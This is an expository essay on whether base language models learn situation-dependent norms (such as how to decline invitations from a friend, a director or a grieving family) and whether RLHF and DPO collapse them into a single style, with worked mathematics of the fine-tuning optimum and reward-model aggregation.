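# Whether pretrained language models hold context-sensitive norms that preference fine-tuning erases

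## How a text predictor becomes an assistant, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and computer code. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers train the base model further until it answers questions, follows instructions and gives replies that people rate highly. Public chatbots are post-trained models.

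People write differently to a bank than to a sister, and a model that predicts both letters well must capture the difference. On one view, pretraining therefore teaches a model how proper conduct and speech vary with the situation, and later training on people's preferences reduces that variety to a single style. Critics doubt either that a base model ever had such norms or that tuning removes them. Much of the disagreement depends on what "have" and "remove" mean, and on which part of post-training is thought to cause the loss.

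### The stages of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training a model family at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the family a convenient case to follow.

Pretraining for Olmo 3 ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. It rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the token that comes next in a document. Developers filter and reweight the documents beforehand, but within a document, a curt forum reply counts as much as a gracious one. Two shorter stages follow. Midtraining uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and an extension stage then accustoms the model to long documents. The team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later training. So a modern base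 model learns from more than ordinary web text, and it may already have some of an assistant's manner before post-training begins.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce supplied answers to example prompts, token by token. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if nothing else constrained the model, the optimum would put all of its probability on the supplied answer, even if many other answers were acceptable. The answers often come from other models. According to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained at this stage on about 2.3 million examples written by two other language models.

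The next stage is preference fine-tuning, which uses judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, which learns from the judgements to give any answer a single score. They then adjust the language model by trial and error, rewarding answers that score highly but subtracting a penalty, called the KL penalty, for moving away from the starting model. Much of the mathematical argument about flattened norms depends on how strong this penalty is.

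Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective in fewer steps. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a test set for finding out which texts a model trained on, defines DPO as tuning the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model. DPO trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The judge can be another model instead of a person, and a GPT model judged some of the pairs used for the chat version of Olmo 3.

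The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a fixed rule replaces the reward model. The model receives a reward when its answer passes a check, for instance when the sum is right or the program runs. This kind of check does not measure tact. In practice, though, the reinforcement stage of Olmo 3 also includes general chat, where no such rule can determine whether an answer is good.

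Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot measures the combined effect of all these stages. The claim about erased norms concerns preference fine-tuning in particular, so testing it requires checkpoints from immediately before and after that stage. Olmo 3 provides both, along with a version called RL-Zero, which goes from the base model straight to reinforcement learning with no SFT or preference data. Most model families don't offer comparable checkpoints, so many studies use "aligned" to cover everything that happened after pretraining.

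### Norms that change with the situation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden "for various members in different situations". Some apply to everyone, or nearly everyone, everywhere. A context-sensitive norm is a standard of conduct or speech whose requirements change with the place, the roles and the people involved. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of loud speech, which is welcome outdoors but rude in a cinema, and of conduct that befits a judge but not a litigant. The paper adds that norms also vary by culture, so that smiling at a stranger is warm in one society and flirtatious in another.

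Declining an invitation is a good everyday example, because the right wording depends heavily on who is asking. Litvinova and Larina (2023), in *Mitigation tools and politeness strategies in invitation refusals*, asked 50 Americans and 70 Russians to write refusals to a friend, a neighbour, a director and a trainee. Of the Americans, 44 per cent told the friend how lovely the party sounded or how much they would have liked to come, but only 14 per cent told the director so. By contrast, 22 per cent thanked the friend and 38 per cent thanked the director. Nearly half suggested another occasion to the trainee, but none did so to the friend or the director. Hardly any of the Russians praised the friend's party, while 60 per cent apologised, compared with 34 per cent of the Americans.

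Suppose a third host, a family in mourning, invites a colleague of the dead man to the meal after the funeral, and he cannot go. "I'd love to, but" would be badly out of place, and a busy Saturday, which is reason enough to miss a birthday, would sound like an insult. He should offer condolences first and then decline briefly. The friend, the employer and the grieving family each call for a different way of declining. Under a house style, all three would get the same courteous paragraph of thanks, regret, a vague reason and good wishes.

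### What people do and what people approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two meanings of "norm". Descriptive norms are what most people do, and injunctive norms are what most people approve or disapprove of. People tend to do what others approve of, so the two usually coincide and are easy to confuse.

What people do can differ from what they approve of, as Cialdini and his co-authors showed in a hospital car park. They left a handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car and watched whether the driver dropped it on the ground. Every two hours they switched the floor between littered and clean. Drivers littered in 41 per cent of cases when the floor was dirty and in 11 per cent when it was clean. When an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill of his own, the gap widened to 54 against 6 per cent. General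 disapproval of littering presumably stayed the same all week, while the visible evidence of how other people behaved changed, as did how much the drivers noticed it.

The same split can occur with invitations. In an office, most people who want to avoid the director's party might invent another engagement, even though nearly all of them agree that people should be honest. A model that predicts the white lie would be right about the descriptive norm, while one that recommends a frank reply would be right about the injunctive norm but do badly on a test of prediction. Litvinova and Larina's questionnaire measures something between the two norms, because people who write a refusal for a researcher may give the answer they think is proper instead of the one they would actually send.

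Much of the evidence on language models measures only one kind of norm. Scoring a model against the choices of real players in a bargaining game tests descriptive norms, while asking it whether an act is acceptable tests injunctive ones. Preference fine-tuning trains on approval, so one would expect it to favour injunctive norms, and a model could get worse at predicting what people do without getting worse at judging what they approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examines the gap between the cooperative, fair answers that raters like and the bluffing and retaliation of people in actual games. Its "normative" is broader than Cialdini's "injunctive", because it also covers solutions that game theory prescribes whether or not people approve of them, such as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing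 strategy alone.

### Three senses of "hold"

A model might hold a norm in the sense that it can predict how people act in a situation. Given an email thread in which a director invites her staff to a party, the model assigns high probability to the kind of refusal an employee would write. Researchers can measure this without generating any text. Shapira and colleagues stop the text where a player must decide and read off the model's probabilities for "accept" and "reject".

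Judging is a different task, in which the model classifies a finished refusal as fitting or rude. A person can do this well and still write clumsy letters, and the same might be true of a model.

The model also has to act on the judgement when a user asks for a reply, by producing one that suits the recipient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes human beings as using a single norm both to guide their own behaviour and to evaluate other people's. A language model that can do one cannot necessarily do the other. Skill at prediction does not guarantee skilful action either. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model which played a game at equilibrium would predict human players poorly, because they regularly depart from it.

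A base model only continues text, so its predictions and actions are hard to tell apart. Leibo and colleagues build a theory of human behaviour on this idea, using a pretrained language model as a picture of the mind. They model a person called Alice as an actor who predicts what Alice would do next and then does it. Each prediction depends on what a person such as Alice does in a situation such as this. If she has an apple and a banana in front of her, and a note says that she is hungry and likes apples, the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. Because the theory is about people, anyone who uses it to credit actual base models with norms is reversing the comparison and needs separate evidence. Prediction and action also stop being the same thing after post-training.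 An assistant has its own manner, and may refuse an invitation differently from how it would predict somebody else would.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding standard than any of these: normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction alone which norms a group enforces. In their experiment, a newcomer joins a group of artificial agents that are answering exam questions. The others share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". The researchers made up the rule, so the newcomer cannot have learned it in pretraining. In some versions the group also has odd habits that nobody enforces, and a competent newcomer would adopt the rule but not the habits.

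### Three senses of "erase"

In its mildest sense, "erase" could mean changing a model's default behaviour, which is what it does when the prompt does not specify a perspective or standard. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Such a default does no harm if context easily overrides it. With invitations, the model might write the warm, chatty refusal whenever the user doesn't say who the host is. If the user names the host but doesn't mention tone, a good default would adapt the tone to the host, while a flattened default would still produce the warm, chatty refusal.

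A more serious loss is that of in-context steerability, a model's ability to change its answers to fit a perspective, person or standard given in the prompt. The model has lost some or all of this ability if the user explains that the hosts are in mourning and asks for a suitable note, but it still writes the chatty refusal. Dierking and colleagues stress that neither a narrow default nor a loss of steerability implies the other. For example, a model can favour one perspective by default and remain fully steerable towards the rest.

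The most serious possibility is that the model has lost the underlying information. Dierking and colleagues test for this by showing the model two answers and asking which one expresses a given perspective. They call it a "won't" failure if the model picks correctly but does not write from that perspective, and a "can't" failure if it cannot pick correctly. Even a "can't" failure does not prove that the information is gone, because the network may still contain it in a form that ordinary questions do not reach. If brief further training on other examples restored the ability, that would be good evidence that the information was still there.

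### The three positions

The loss view is that pretraining gives a model norms that vary with the situation and that preference fine-tuning collapses them into one style. The best support for the claim about pretraining is the theory of Leibo and colleagues, an earlier version of which appeared as *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). The view would be weakened if base models did not adjust their refusals to the host, or if a tuned model given only the host's identity adjusted them as well as its base model. If the norms had already collapsed by the end of SFT, the loss would be real but preference fine-tuning would not have caused it.

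On the sceptical view, pretraining captures only which words go together, so a model can sound apt in familiar settings without having any norm for later training to erase. Wynn and colleagues come close to this view when they distinguish behavioural mimicry from normative competence. Success in cases where the words mislead would count against it. For example, if a bereaved family sent a bright card inviting guests to "celebrate" the dead man's life, a base model that still answered with condolences would be tracking the situation despite the party vocabulary. A base model that learned an invented rule from a group but ignored the group's mere habits would also be tracking the situation. Failure on this second test is harder to interpret in a finished assistant, such as the Claude Sonnet model that Wynn and colleagues included, because pretraining might never have given it the competence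 or post-training might have removed it.

The selection view is that fine-tuning makes one of the many behaviors learned in pretraining the default and leaves the others available through prompting. This view predicts narrow defaults, so finding them, however extreme, is not evidence against it. The view would fail if a fine-tuned model, given a full description of the family's loss and a plain instruction to write with that in mind, kept producing the refusal meant for a friend's birthday and could no longer tell which of two notes was suitable, even though its base model could write a suitable note and recognize one.

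## The case that predicting text teaches the norms of situations

The loss view starts from the claim that pretraining a network only to predict text teaches it how people behave with friends, with employers and at funerals. The argument for this claim combines a mathematical fact about the training objective with observations about what people write.

### What the training objective rewards

A model's loss at each position in a document is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In base 2, the loss is one bit if that probability was a half and two bits if it was a quarter. Pretraining adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over the training text, called the cross-entropy loss.

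Let q(x|c) be the true frequency with which token x follows context c, and p(x|c) the probability that the model assigns to it. The expected loss in that context, −Σ q(x|c) log p(x|c), is the sum of the entropy of q and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and p. The entropy measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. So the loss is lowest when the model matches the true distribution of text in every context.

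Suppose the training text contains equal numbers of refusals to three kinds of host, and every refusal opens in one of three ways. The percentages here are invented.

| Host | "I'd love to, but" | "Thank you for inviting me" | "I am so sorry for your loss" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Director | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Grieving family | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Best guess without knowing the host | 33% | 37% | 30% |

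A predictor that takes the host into account can match each of the first three rows, with an average loss of 0.64 bits. This loss comes from differences among people writing to the same kind of host. A predictor that ignores the host can at best match the last row, which averages the other three. Its loss is 1.58 bits, and it gives condolences a 30 per cent probability even in letters to friends who are having a party. The gap of 0.94 bits is the mutual information between host and opening, which measures how much knowing the host helps in predicting the opening. More training on the same letters will close the gap only if the predictions come to depend on the host.

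To predict a refusal, the model has to infer whether the host is, say, a director or a grieving family, using the salutation, the wording of the invitation or a mention of the hospital three emails earlier. The writer already knew who the host was, so in one respect predicting the refusal is harder than writing it.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the person likely to have written the text so far, and that these properties then shape what it generates, much as a speaker's intentions shape speech. He calls this modelling intentional communication "in a specific, narrow sense", and finds support for it in earlier experiments, even though the models of the time were error-prone. His argument answers a common objection that a model cannot capture the purposes behind language because it is trained only on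 documents, with no direct evidence of what the writers believed or wanted.

If a network assigns different probabilities in two contexts, its internal state must also differ, because it computes the probabilities from that state. In this thin sense, it represents the difference between the contexts. The representation could be a general notion of bereavement or a long list of cues such as "funeral" and "passed away", and critics argue that such cues would be enough without any grasp of meaning. One reason to favour the general notion is that people announce a death in countless ways, and a network of limited size needs less capacity to cover them with one internal state than with a separate entry for each. But the loss depends only on the probabilities, so we cannot infer from it which form a given network has learned.

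### From varied text to norms

Text also varies for reasons unrelated to proper conduct, such as dialect, topic and typing errors. Predicting text can teach norms only if some of the variation comes from people following them. Refusal letters meet this condition because their writers were trying to be polite.

People also write about whether others have behaved properly. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an essay arguing that models' good behavior comes largely from pretraining, points out that a promise binds the speaker and an accusation calls for a response. Someone making an excuse admits that a standard exists and asks for an exception. A model cannot predict such exchanges well unless it tracks how each move bears on the next. In Cialdini's terms, the refusals are evidence of descriptive norms, and the complaints and apologies that follow a bad refusal are evidence of injunctive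 norms. To predict an advice columnist's answer to a man who skipped a funeral meal to watch football, the model has to expect disapproval.

The essay calls the result a "normative prior", meaning a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how ideas such as help and harm relate. It describes this knowledge as ranging from thin to thick. Thin knowledge includes recognizing that "please" calls for a response or that a threat differs from a request, while thick knowledge includes whole frameworks for what is fair or honest. The essay suggests that the two may be continuous, so that a large enough model trained on enough text would acquire much of both. This is a conjecture. A model's ability to tell a threat from a request is weak evidence that it can judge whether a will divides an estate fairly, because the tasks are so different.

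Cosmos Institute also says it would count against its view if base models' tendency towards human behaviour did not change with the framing of the prompt. But a model that had learned only which words go together would also respond to framing, so such a change is only weak evidence for the view over its main rival.

### Conduct as pattern completion

Leibo and colleagues use the connection between prediction and norms to build a theory of how people decide what to do. They take three questions from the political scientists March and Olsen. A person asks what kind of situation she is in, then what kind of person she is, and finally "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Her answer to the last question becomes her action. The questions describe, fairly abstractly, what information goes into a decision and in what order, and the researchers do not suppose that people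 recite them to themselves.

In the formal version, a person receives an observation as text. She adds relevant memories to it and may also add inferences, such as how long it is until her next meal. A pattern-completion network, which works like a language model, then samples an action as the continuation of this text. If Alice remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she becomes less likely to eat the one on the table. Unlike a friend's request to save that apple, which matters on one occasion, the prohibition comes to mind whenever apples are present. She doesn't need to retrieve a memory that the plate beside the apple is inedible, because the network's weights already contain that knowledge.

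The same division separates explicit norms from implicit ones. People can state explicit norms as rules, such as laws and proverbs. These begin as memories and affect conduct when a person brings them to mind, which Leibo and colleagues compare to a language model adapting to instructions or examples in its prompt. Implicit norms are hard to put into words. Most people keep a suitable distance in conversation without being able to say what the distance is. In the theory, repetition stores these norms in the network's weights. A rule that someone recalls often enough gradually becomes a habit, which the researchers liken to fine-tuning.

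This would explain why people stay polite when distracted. Applying an explicit rule takes a chain of reasoning, which a second task, such as rehearsing a string of digits, interrupts. Following an implicit norm takes only a short, highly probable completion. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments on moral judgement that fit this pattern, in which mental load interferes with unusual, calculated verdicts but not with quick, intuitive ones.

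On their definition, a habit becomes a norm when a widely shared custom of approval or disapproval supports it. They call expressions of approval or disapproval sanctions and define them by their effect on prediction. A remark is a sanction if hearing it reverses which of two actions a person is more likely to take. The offender need not hear it. Someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully changes what the friend expects of prime ministers, without punishing the prime minister. The definition suits the argument about pretraining well, because much public writing consists of remarks like this about people who will never read them.

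The theory does not include a scalar reward, a single number that a person tries to maximise. Economic theories of norms usually need one, which the modeller must specify in advance. Leibo and colleagues treat weighing costs and benefits as one more learned practice, which is appropriate for an economist or a manager but may be inappropriate elsewhere. A network trained on enough business writing will complete a sentence about the best way to raise quarterly profits with a profitable plan, without itself valuing profit. They cite Hadza bow makers as an example of expertise without calculation. Hunting with these bows supplies most of the meat in the Hadza diet, yet expert makers did not know some of the trade-offs in the design, and many justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way.

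*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* argues for dropping reward because this makes the theory simpler. It grants that theories with and without reward are both flexible enough to fit all the facts. Simplicity is hard to judge here, because the theory removes a single number, the reward, but relies on a network that has absorbed a whole culture. The paper replies that reward theories also need such a network, to supply common sense, and then need the reward as well. This dispute is about how best to model human beings, and the argument about language models does not depend on its outcome.

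### What the theory claims about language models

The 2026 paper by Leibo and colleagues is about people. To connect it to real language models, they assume that adults who share a culture and a language would complete a familiar situation in nearly the same way, and that a model trained on enough of that culture's writing can stand in for what those adults share. They add that a model trained only on text from 1950 would acquire very different implicit norms about gender and authority from one trained on text from 2025. If so, a base model's norms depend on its corpus. A corpus drawn from the whole web mixes many cultures, so its average may not describe any of them.

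*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* discusses a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. In 2016, safety researchers gave this as an example of a hard problem, because a designer would have to write a reward function covering every such case. The paper argues that a language model can already predict which object someone is likely to miss, and that a developer can simply tell it to act as a human caretaker would. On this view, the model typically fails by losing track of that role.

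The paper also explains why chatbots sound bland, and its explanation differs from the loss view. One cause is missing context. A person talking to a chatbot knows who she is, what she wants and who made the program. The chatbot usually has no information about her beyond what she has typed, and may be unable to tell whether it is addressing one person or an audience, so bland language is the safe choice. The other cause is design. Companies decide what voice they want, and they can instruct the people who rate answers to follow a rubric instead of their own taste. To supply the missing context, the paper favours adding details to the prompt, such as the user's region and social role, the purpose of the app or the day's holidays.

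If missing context were the whole explanation, a chatbot that sent a breezy refusal to a grieving family would write a suitable one as soon as it learned of the death. But the theory also allows for a change that added context would not undo. Leibo and colleagues class RLHF among the methods that instil implicit norms, because it alters the weights, and they hold that implicit norms usually prevail over explicit ones when the two conflict. As a parallel, they note that training is more reliable than prompting. A house style trained into the weights might therefore persist despite an instruction to write differently. Yet the 2024 paper also observes that a user can often get a modern model to drop its values and take on another character just by asking, and it calls such models "pluripotent". Both observations may be right for different behaviours, but the theory does not specify which applies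 to the tone of a condolence letter.

### A simulator of many speakers

Some writers on AI alignment describe a base model as a simulator. They distinguish the model, which is a rule for extending text, from the characters in that text. Given the opening of a letter, a good base model continues it in character, whether the letter writer is a miser or a generous uncle. A character can have goals and scruples that the model doesn't have. Leibo and colleagues use the same idea in their account of Alice, and they cite Shanahan and colleagues (2023) for the view that a language model role-plays the part its prompt describes.

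The word "simulator" is defensible only as a claim that repeated sampling produces text that develops roughly as a particular kind of writer's would. It may misleadingly suggest that the network contains a working copy of the writer's world and runs it forward. Andreas goes somewhat further than the defensible claim by saying that the network represents some properties of the writer, which makes his version easier to test.

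On the simulator view, a base model has many speakers' norms but none of its own, and the prompt determines whose apply. In the theory of appropriateness, people draw on a lifetime of memories to answer the question "what kind of person am I?", whereas a base model's answer depends on each new prompt.

Post-training gives the model a default character. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes how its writer changed his mind about what this training does. He had thought that human feedback taught ChatGPT to stop simulating and simply answer questions or carry out tasks. He came to see ChatGPT as still a simulator, now playing a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. The second view makes it easier to believe that the model can still play other characters. On either view, a fixed character can vary its manner. A good butler is recognisably the same man at a wedding and at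 a funeral, but he speaks differently at each. If the assistant writes the same note to the friend and to the widow, the choice of a role alone does not explain it.

### What text leaves out

Mathematically, an ideal predictor matches the distribution of text in its training data. But norms govern how people behave, and writing is a skewed record of behavior.

People write about what surprises them. Suppose that one guest in a hundred behaves badly at funerals, and that a bad guest is fifty times as likely as a good one to end up in someone's story. Bad guests will then make up about a third of the funeral guests in the text. A model that matched the text perfectly would greatly overestimate bad behaviour unless the context showed that nothing unusual was going on. This mainly distorts what the model learns about descriptive norms. Stories about bad guests tend to include the outrage they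 caused, so these stories may teach the injunctive norm rather well.

Norms so obvious that nobody mentions them pose the opposite problem. Few people write that they lowered their voice in a library. A predictor can still learn some of these norms indirectly, from characters who whisper among the shelves without comment, or from the irritation when somebody shouts. Leibo and colleagues use the plate that Alice doesn't eat to illustrate this tacit knowledge. The example is plausible, but it is part of a thought experiment, not a measurement. Ordinary refusals are also a problem, because most of them happen in speech or private messages. Those on public web pages come disproportionately from novels, etiquette guides and templates, where people are more polite than usual.

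Some societies also write far more of the available text than others. In Litvinova and Larina's questionnaire, the Russians apologised to the friend more often than the Americans did. If a model's corpus contains many more American letters, a prompt that does not indicate the writer's country will produce a mostly American answer, which is correct as a prediction of the corpus. A letter in Russian provides that cue, so the training objective rewards predicting Russian manners, though the model has fewer examples to learn them from. Developers' filtering changes the proportions again. Cosmos Institute accepts that the normative prior depends on the make-up of the corpus, and regards this as compatible with its main claim that the prior exists. It is compatible, but the norms a model learns for a situation will often be those recorded by one group of writers.

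### Rare situations

A low average loss can hide large errors in unusual cases. Suppose the three hosts have the same invented percentages as before, but of every thousand invitations, 600 come from friends, 399 from directors and one from a grieving family. A predictor that recognises friends perfectly but treats the grieving family as another director has an average loss less than 0.01 bits above the minimum. Yet in a letter to the bereaved, it gives condolences a probability of about 0.2 per cent, when the true figure is 90 per cent. Confusing friends with directors would raise the loss about thirty times as much, so training pushes much harder to correct that mistake.

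Real training never reaches the minimum loss, because the data and the network are both finite. A model tends to learn common distinctions before rare ones, so the subtle norms of an uncommon situation may be among the last things it learns. Larger models and more text should help, but a falling average loss does not show that a model has improved in any particular situation. Researchers have to test that situation directly, as Shapira and colleagues do for bargaining games.

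### Predicting a norm and being guided by it

Even a perfect predictor might have no commitment to the norms it predicts. Pretraining penalizes a model for predicting the next word badly, not for being rude. If someone writing to a widow actually sent a joke, a model that predicted condolences has a higher loss than one that predicted the joke. So when a prompt implies that the writer is rude, an ideal base model writes a rude letter.

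Cosmos Institute illustrates this objection with an actor who plays saints and villains equally well and is not thereby a saint. It replies that a system trained on the full range of human judgement has already learned the structure that post-training needs, so post-training can bring out helpful conduct without building it from nothing. It adds that when nobody is steering the model elsewhere, the most probable continuations already reflect the norms in the text. This plausibly explains why assistants are easier to train from base models than from untrained networks. It does not show that a model is committed to the norms it predicts, and Cosmos Institute itself says that models inherit the full moral range of the people who wrote the text, including their habit of cutting corners under pressure.

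A base model's commitment to norms may matter less to the dispute about erased norms than it first appears. The loss view requires only that the model produce a considerate letter when the text shows a considerate colleague writing to the bereaved, and a different letter when the same colleague writes to a friend. The model doesn't have to care about the bereaved to do this. The prediction argument gives good reason to expect this ability for occasions that people write about often and candidly, but much less reason to expect it for a funeral meal in a society that rarely appears in the corpus.

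## The case that optimising a learned reward flattens those norms

The loss view's second claim is that preference fine-tuning merges a base model's different ways of replying into one. Much of the argument is mathematical. The fine-tuning objective has an exact solution, from which one can calculate how far a small difference in ratings shifts the model's replies.

### The solution of the training objective

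For a prompt x, let π_base(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives to reply y, and let r(x,y) be the reward model's score for that reply. The starting model is usually the checkpoint that SFT produced. RLHF looks for new probabilities π(y|x) that maximise

E_π[r(x,y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base).

The first term is the average score of the tuned model's replies, and the second is the KL penalty. The number β is the inverse temperature, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. All values below follow this convention, which Dierking and colleagues also use, but many papers write β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β here.

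The best possible tuned model is

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(β r(x,y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = (1/β)(log π* − log π_base + log Z). Put this expression into the objective, and the terms in log π_base cancel, leaving

(1/β) log Z(x) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π*).

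Training cannot change the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives the same proof for models that generate images and other data, and lists its conditions. Z must be positive and finite, and the relevant expected rewards and divergences must be finite. A language model with bounded scores and replies of limited length meets these conditions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out that maximising the objective is therefore the same as bringing the model closer to a fixed target, π*, which is also the target of DPO.

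For two replies a and b, Z cancels, and the odds are

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_base(a)/π_base(b) × exp(β[r(a) − r(b)]).

So tuning multiplies the starting odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward.

### How a slim majority becomes a rule

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers a to b is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)). Suppose a user asks for help declining a party invitation, and 55 per cent of raters prefer a warm reply while 45 per cent prefer a brief one. The reward gap is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. How often the tuned model writes the warm reply depends on β and on the starting model:

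| β | Starting model gives warm reply 50% | Starting model gives warm reply 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 10 | 88% | 45% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, the tuned model reproduces the raters' split at β = 1. At β = 50, it writes the brief reply about once in 23,000 attempts, although nearly half of the raters preferred it. With no penalty, the optimum always gives the majority's answer, even when raters split 51 to 49, an example given in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024).

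Only the product of β and the reward gap matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Readers can therefore infer little about the strength of the training from a published penalty weight unless they also know the scale of the rewards.

Developers sometimes want this narrowing. If 55 per cent of raters recognise the correct answer to a sum, a model that always gives that answer is better than one that gives it 55 per cent of the time. With refusals, the minority may have a different and equally acceptable taste. The reward model cannot distinguish these cases from the vote alone. It also scores each reply separately, so it cannot reward a model for varying its replies to the same prompt, such as by writing warmly sometimes and briefly at other times.

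Collecting more ratings would estimate the 55 per cent more precisely but would not change the optimum. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make this point about preference objectives generally and contrast them with SFT. SFT on a varied set of human answers trains a model to match how often people give each one, whereas reward maximisation trains it to get the highest score. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models on people's answers to three large social surveys, and more data brought the variety of the models' answers close to that of the respondents.

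### When the ratings come from different settings

Raters might split 55 to 45 because their tastes differ, but they could also have different situations in mind. Suppose a developer pools ratings from an office email program and a messaging app for friends, without recording the source of each rating. The email program supplies 70 per cent of the ratings, and raters there prefer a formal refusal 70 per cent of the time. The messaging app supplies the other 30 per cent, and raters there prefer the formal refusal only 10 per cent of the time. In the pooled data, the formal refusal wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 52 per cent of comparisons.

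A reward model that isn't given the setting scores the formal reply higher than the informal one by ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08, in every setting. If the starting model chooses each reply half the time, the tuned model chooses the formal one 69 per cent of the time at β = 10 and 98 per cent at β = 50. People using the messaging app then get stiff refusals to send to their friends, although nine in ten of the ratings from that app favoured the informal reply.

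Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects the ratings but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the rater's instructions and the day of the week. They prove that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats an alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly random comparison pairs, a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores, and a small penalty on large scores to ensure a unique solution.

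When there are only two replies, the Borda count favours the one that wins the majority of comparisons. With more, it can favour a reply that is nobody's first choice. For example, three equal groups of raters might compare four refusals of an invitation, with one group picturing the host as a friend, another as a director and the third as a grieving family. The refusals are a warm one, a formal one, a note of condolence, and a courteous one that would be acceptable to any host. Each group likes the refusal written for its own host best and the courteous one second, and is indifferent between the other two. The courteous refusal beats each of the others in two-thirds of comparisons, while the three tailored refusals tie with one another, so the courteous one has the highest Borda count.

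The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes exactly, giving the courteous paragraph a reward ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than each of the others. If the starting model uses all four equally, the tuned model writes the courteous paragraph 40 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99.7 per cent at β = 10. This is perhaps the clearest way for tuning to produce a house style. It can happen even if no rater likes the bland reply best, as long as each prefers it to a reply meant for somebody else's situation.

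Comparisons also don't record how much a reply matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The omission slightly improves the answers for most users but may keep a poorer student from affording college. A breezy note to a bereaved family could do similar harm, because the family's distress would count for no more than a friend's mild preference for a joke.

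A better method of fitting the votes would not solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context do not always contain enough information to identify the reply with the highest average benefit. They also report that the learned ranking agrees with the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to every reply's value, and that distribution is not too unusual. Refusals probably do not meet this condition, since the value of a joke depends on the host much more than the value of a plain thank-you does.

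Their experiments used real preference data from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The reward model's input did not include which question the rater had answered. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7 per cent of pairs. Training on both sets raised this to 25.1 per cent, so pooling the ratings weakened a standard that one group of raters had expressed clearly.

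They also trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each reply, and estimated how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. In one version of the method, the text explained 89 per cent of the variation in the helpfulness data, 77 per cent in the harmlessness data and 53 per cent in the combined data. In another version, the figures were 63, 53 and 41 per cent. Both versions therefore detect the mixture, but their results differ too much for either to be a good estimate of how much hidden context ordinary preference data contains. The mixed data also differed in labelling instructions, which is a cruder difference than the one between a friend's party and a funeral.

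### Preference collapse and the starting model

Besides pooled ratings, the KL penalty is another possible source of skew. Xiao and colleagues argue that it would make RLHF misrepresent people's preferences even with a perfect reward model, because it carries over the starting model's tendencies. At β = 1, the tuned model's odds between two replies are the raters' odds multiplied by the starting model's odds, so they match the raters' odds only if the starting model gave both replies equal probability. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect. Raters favour the warm reply by 55 to 45, yet the tuned model writes it only 12 per cent of the time because the starting model rarely did.

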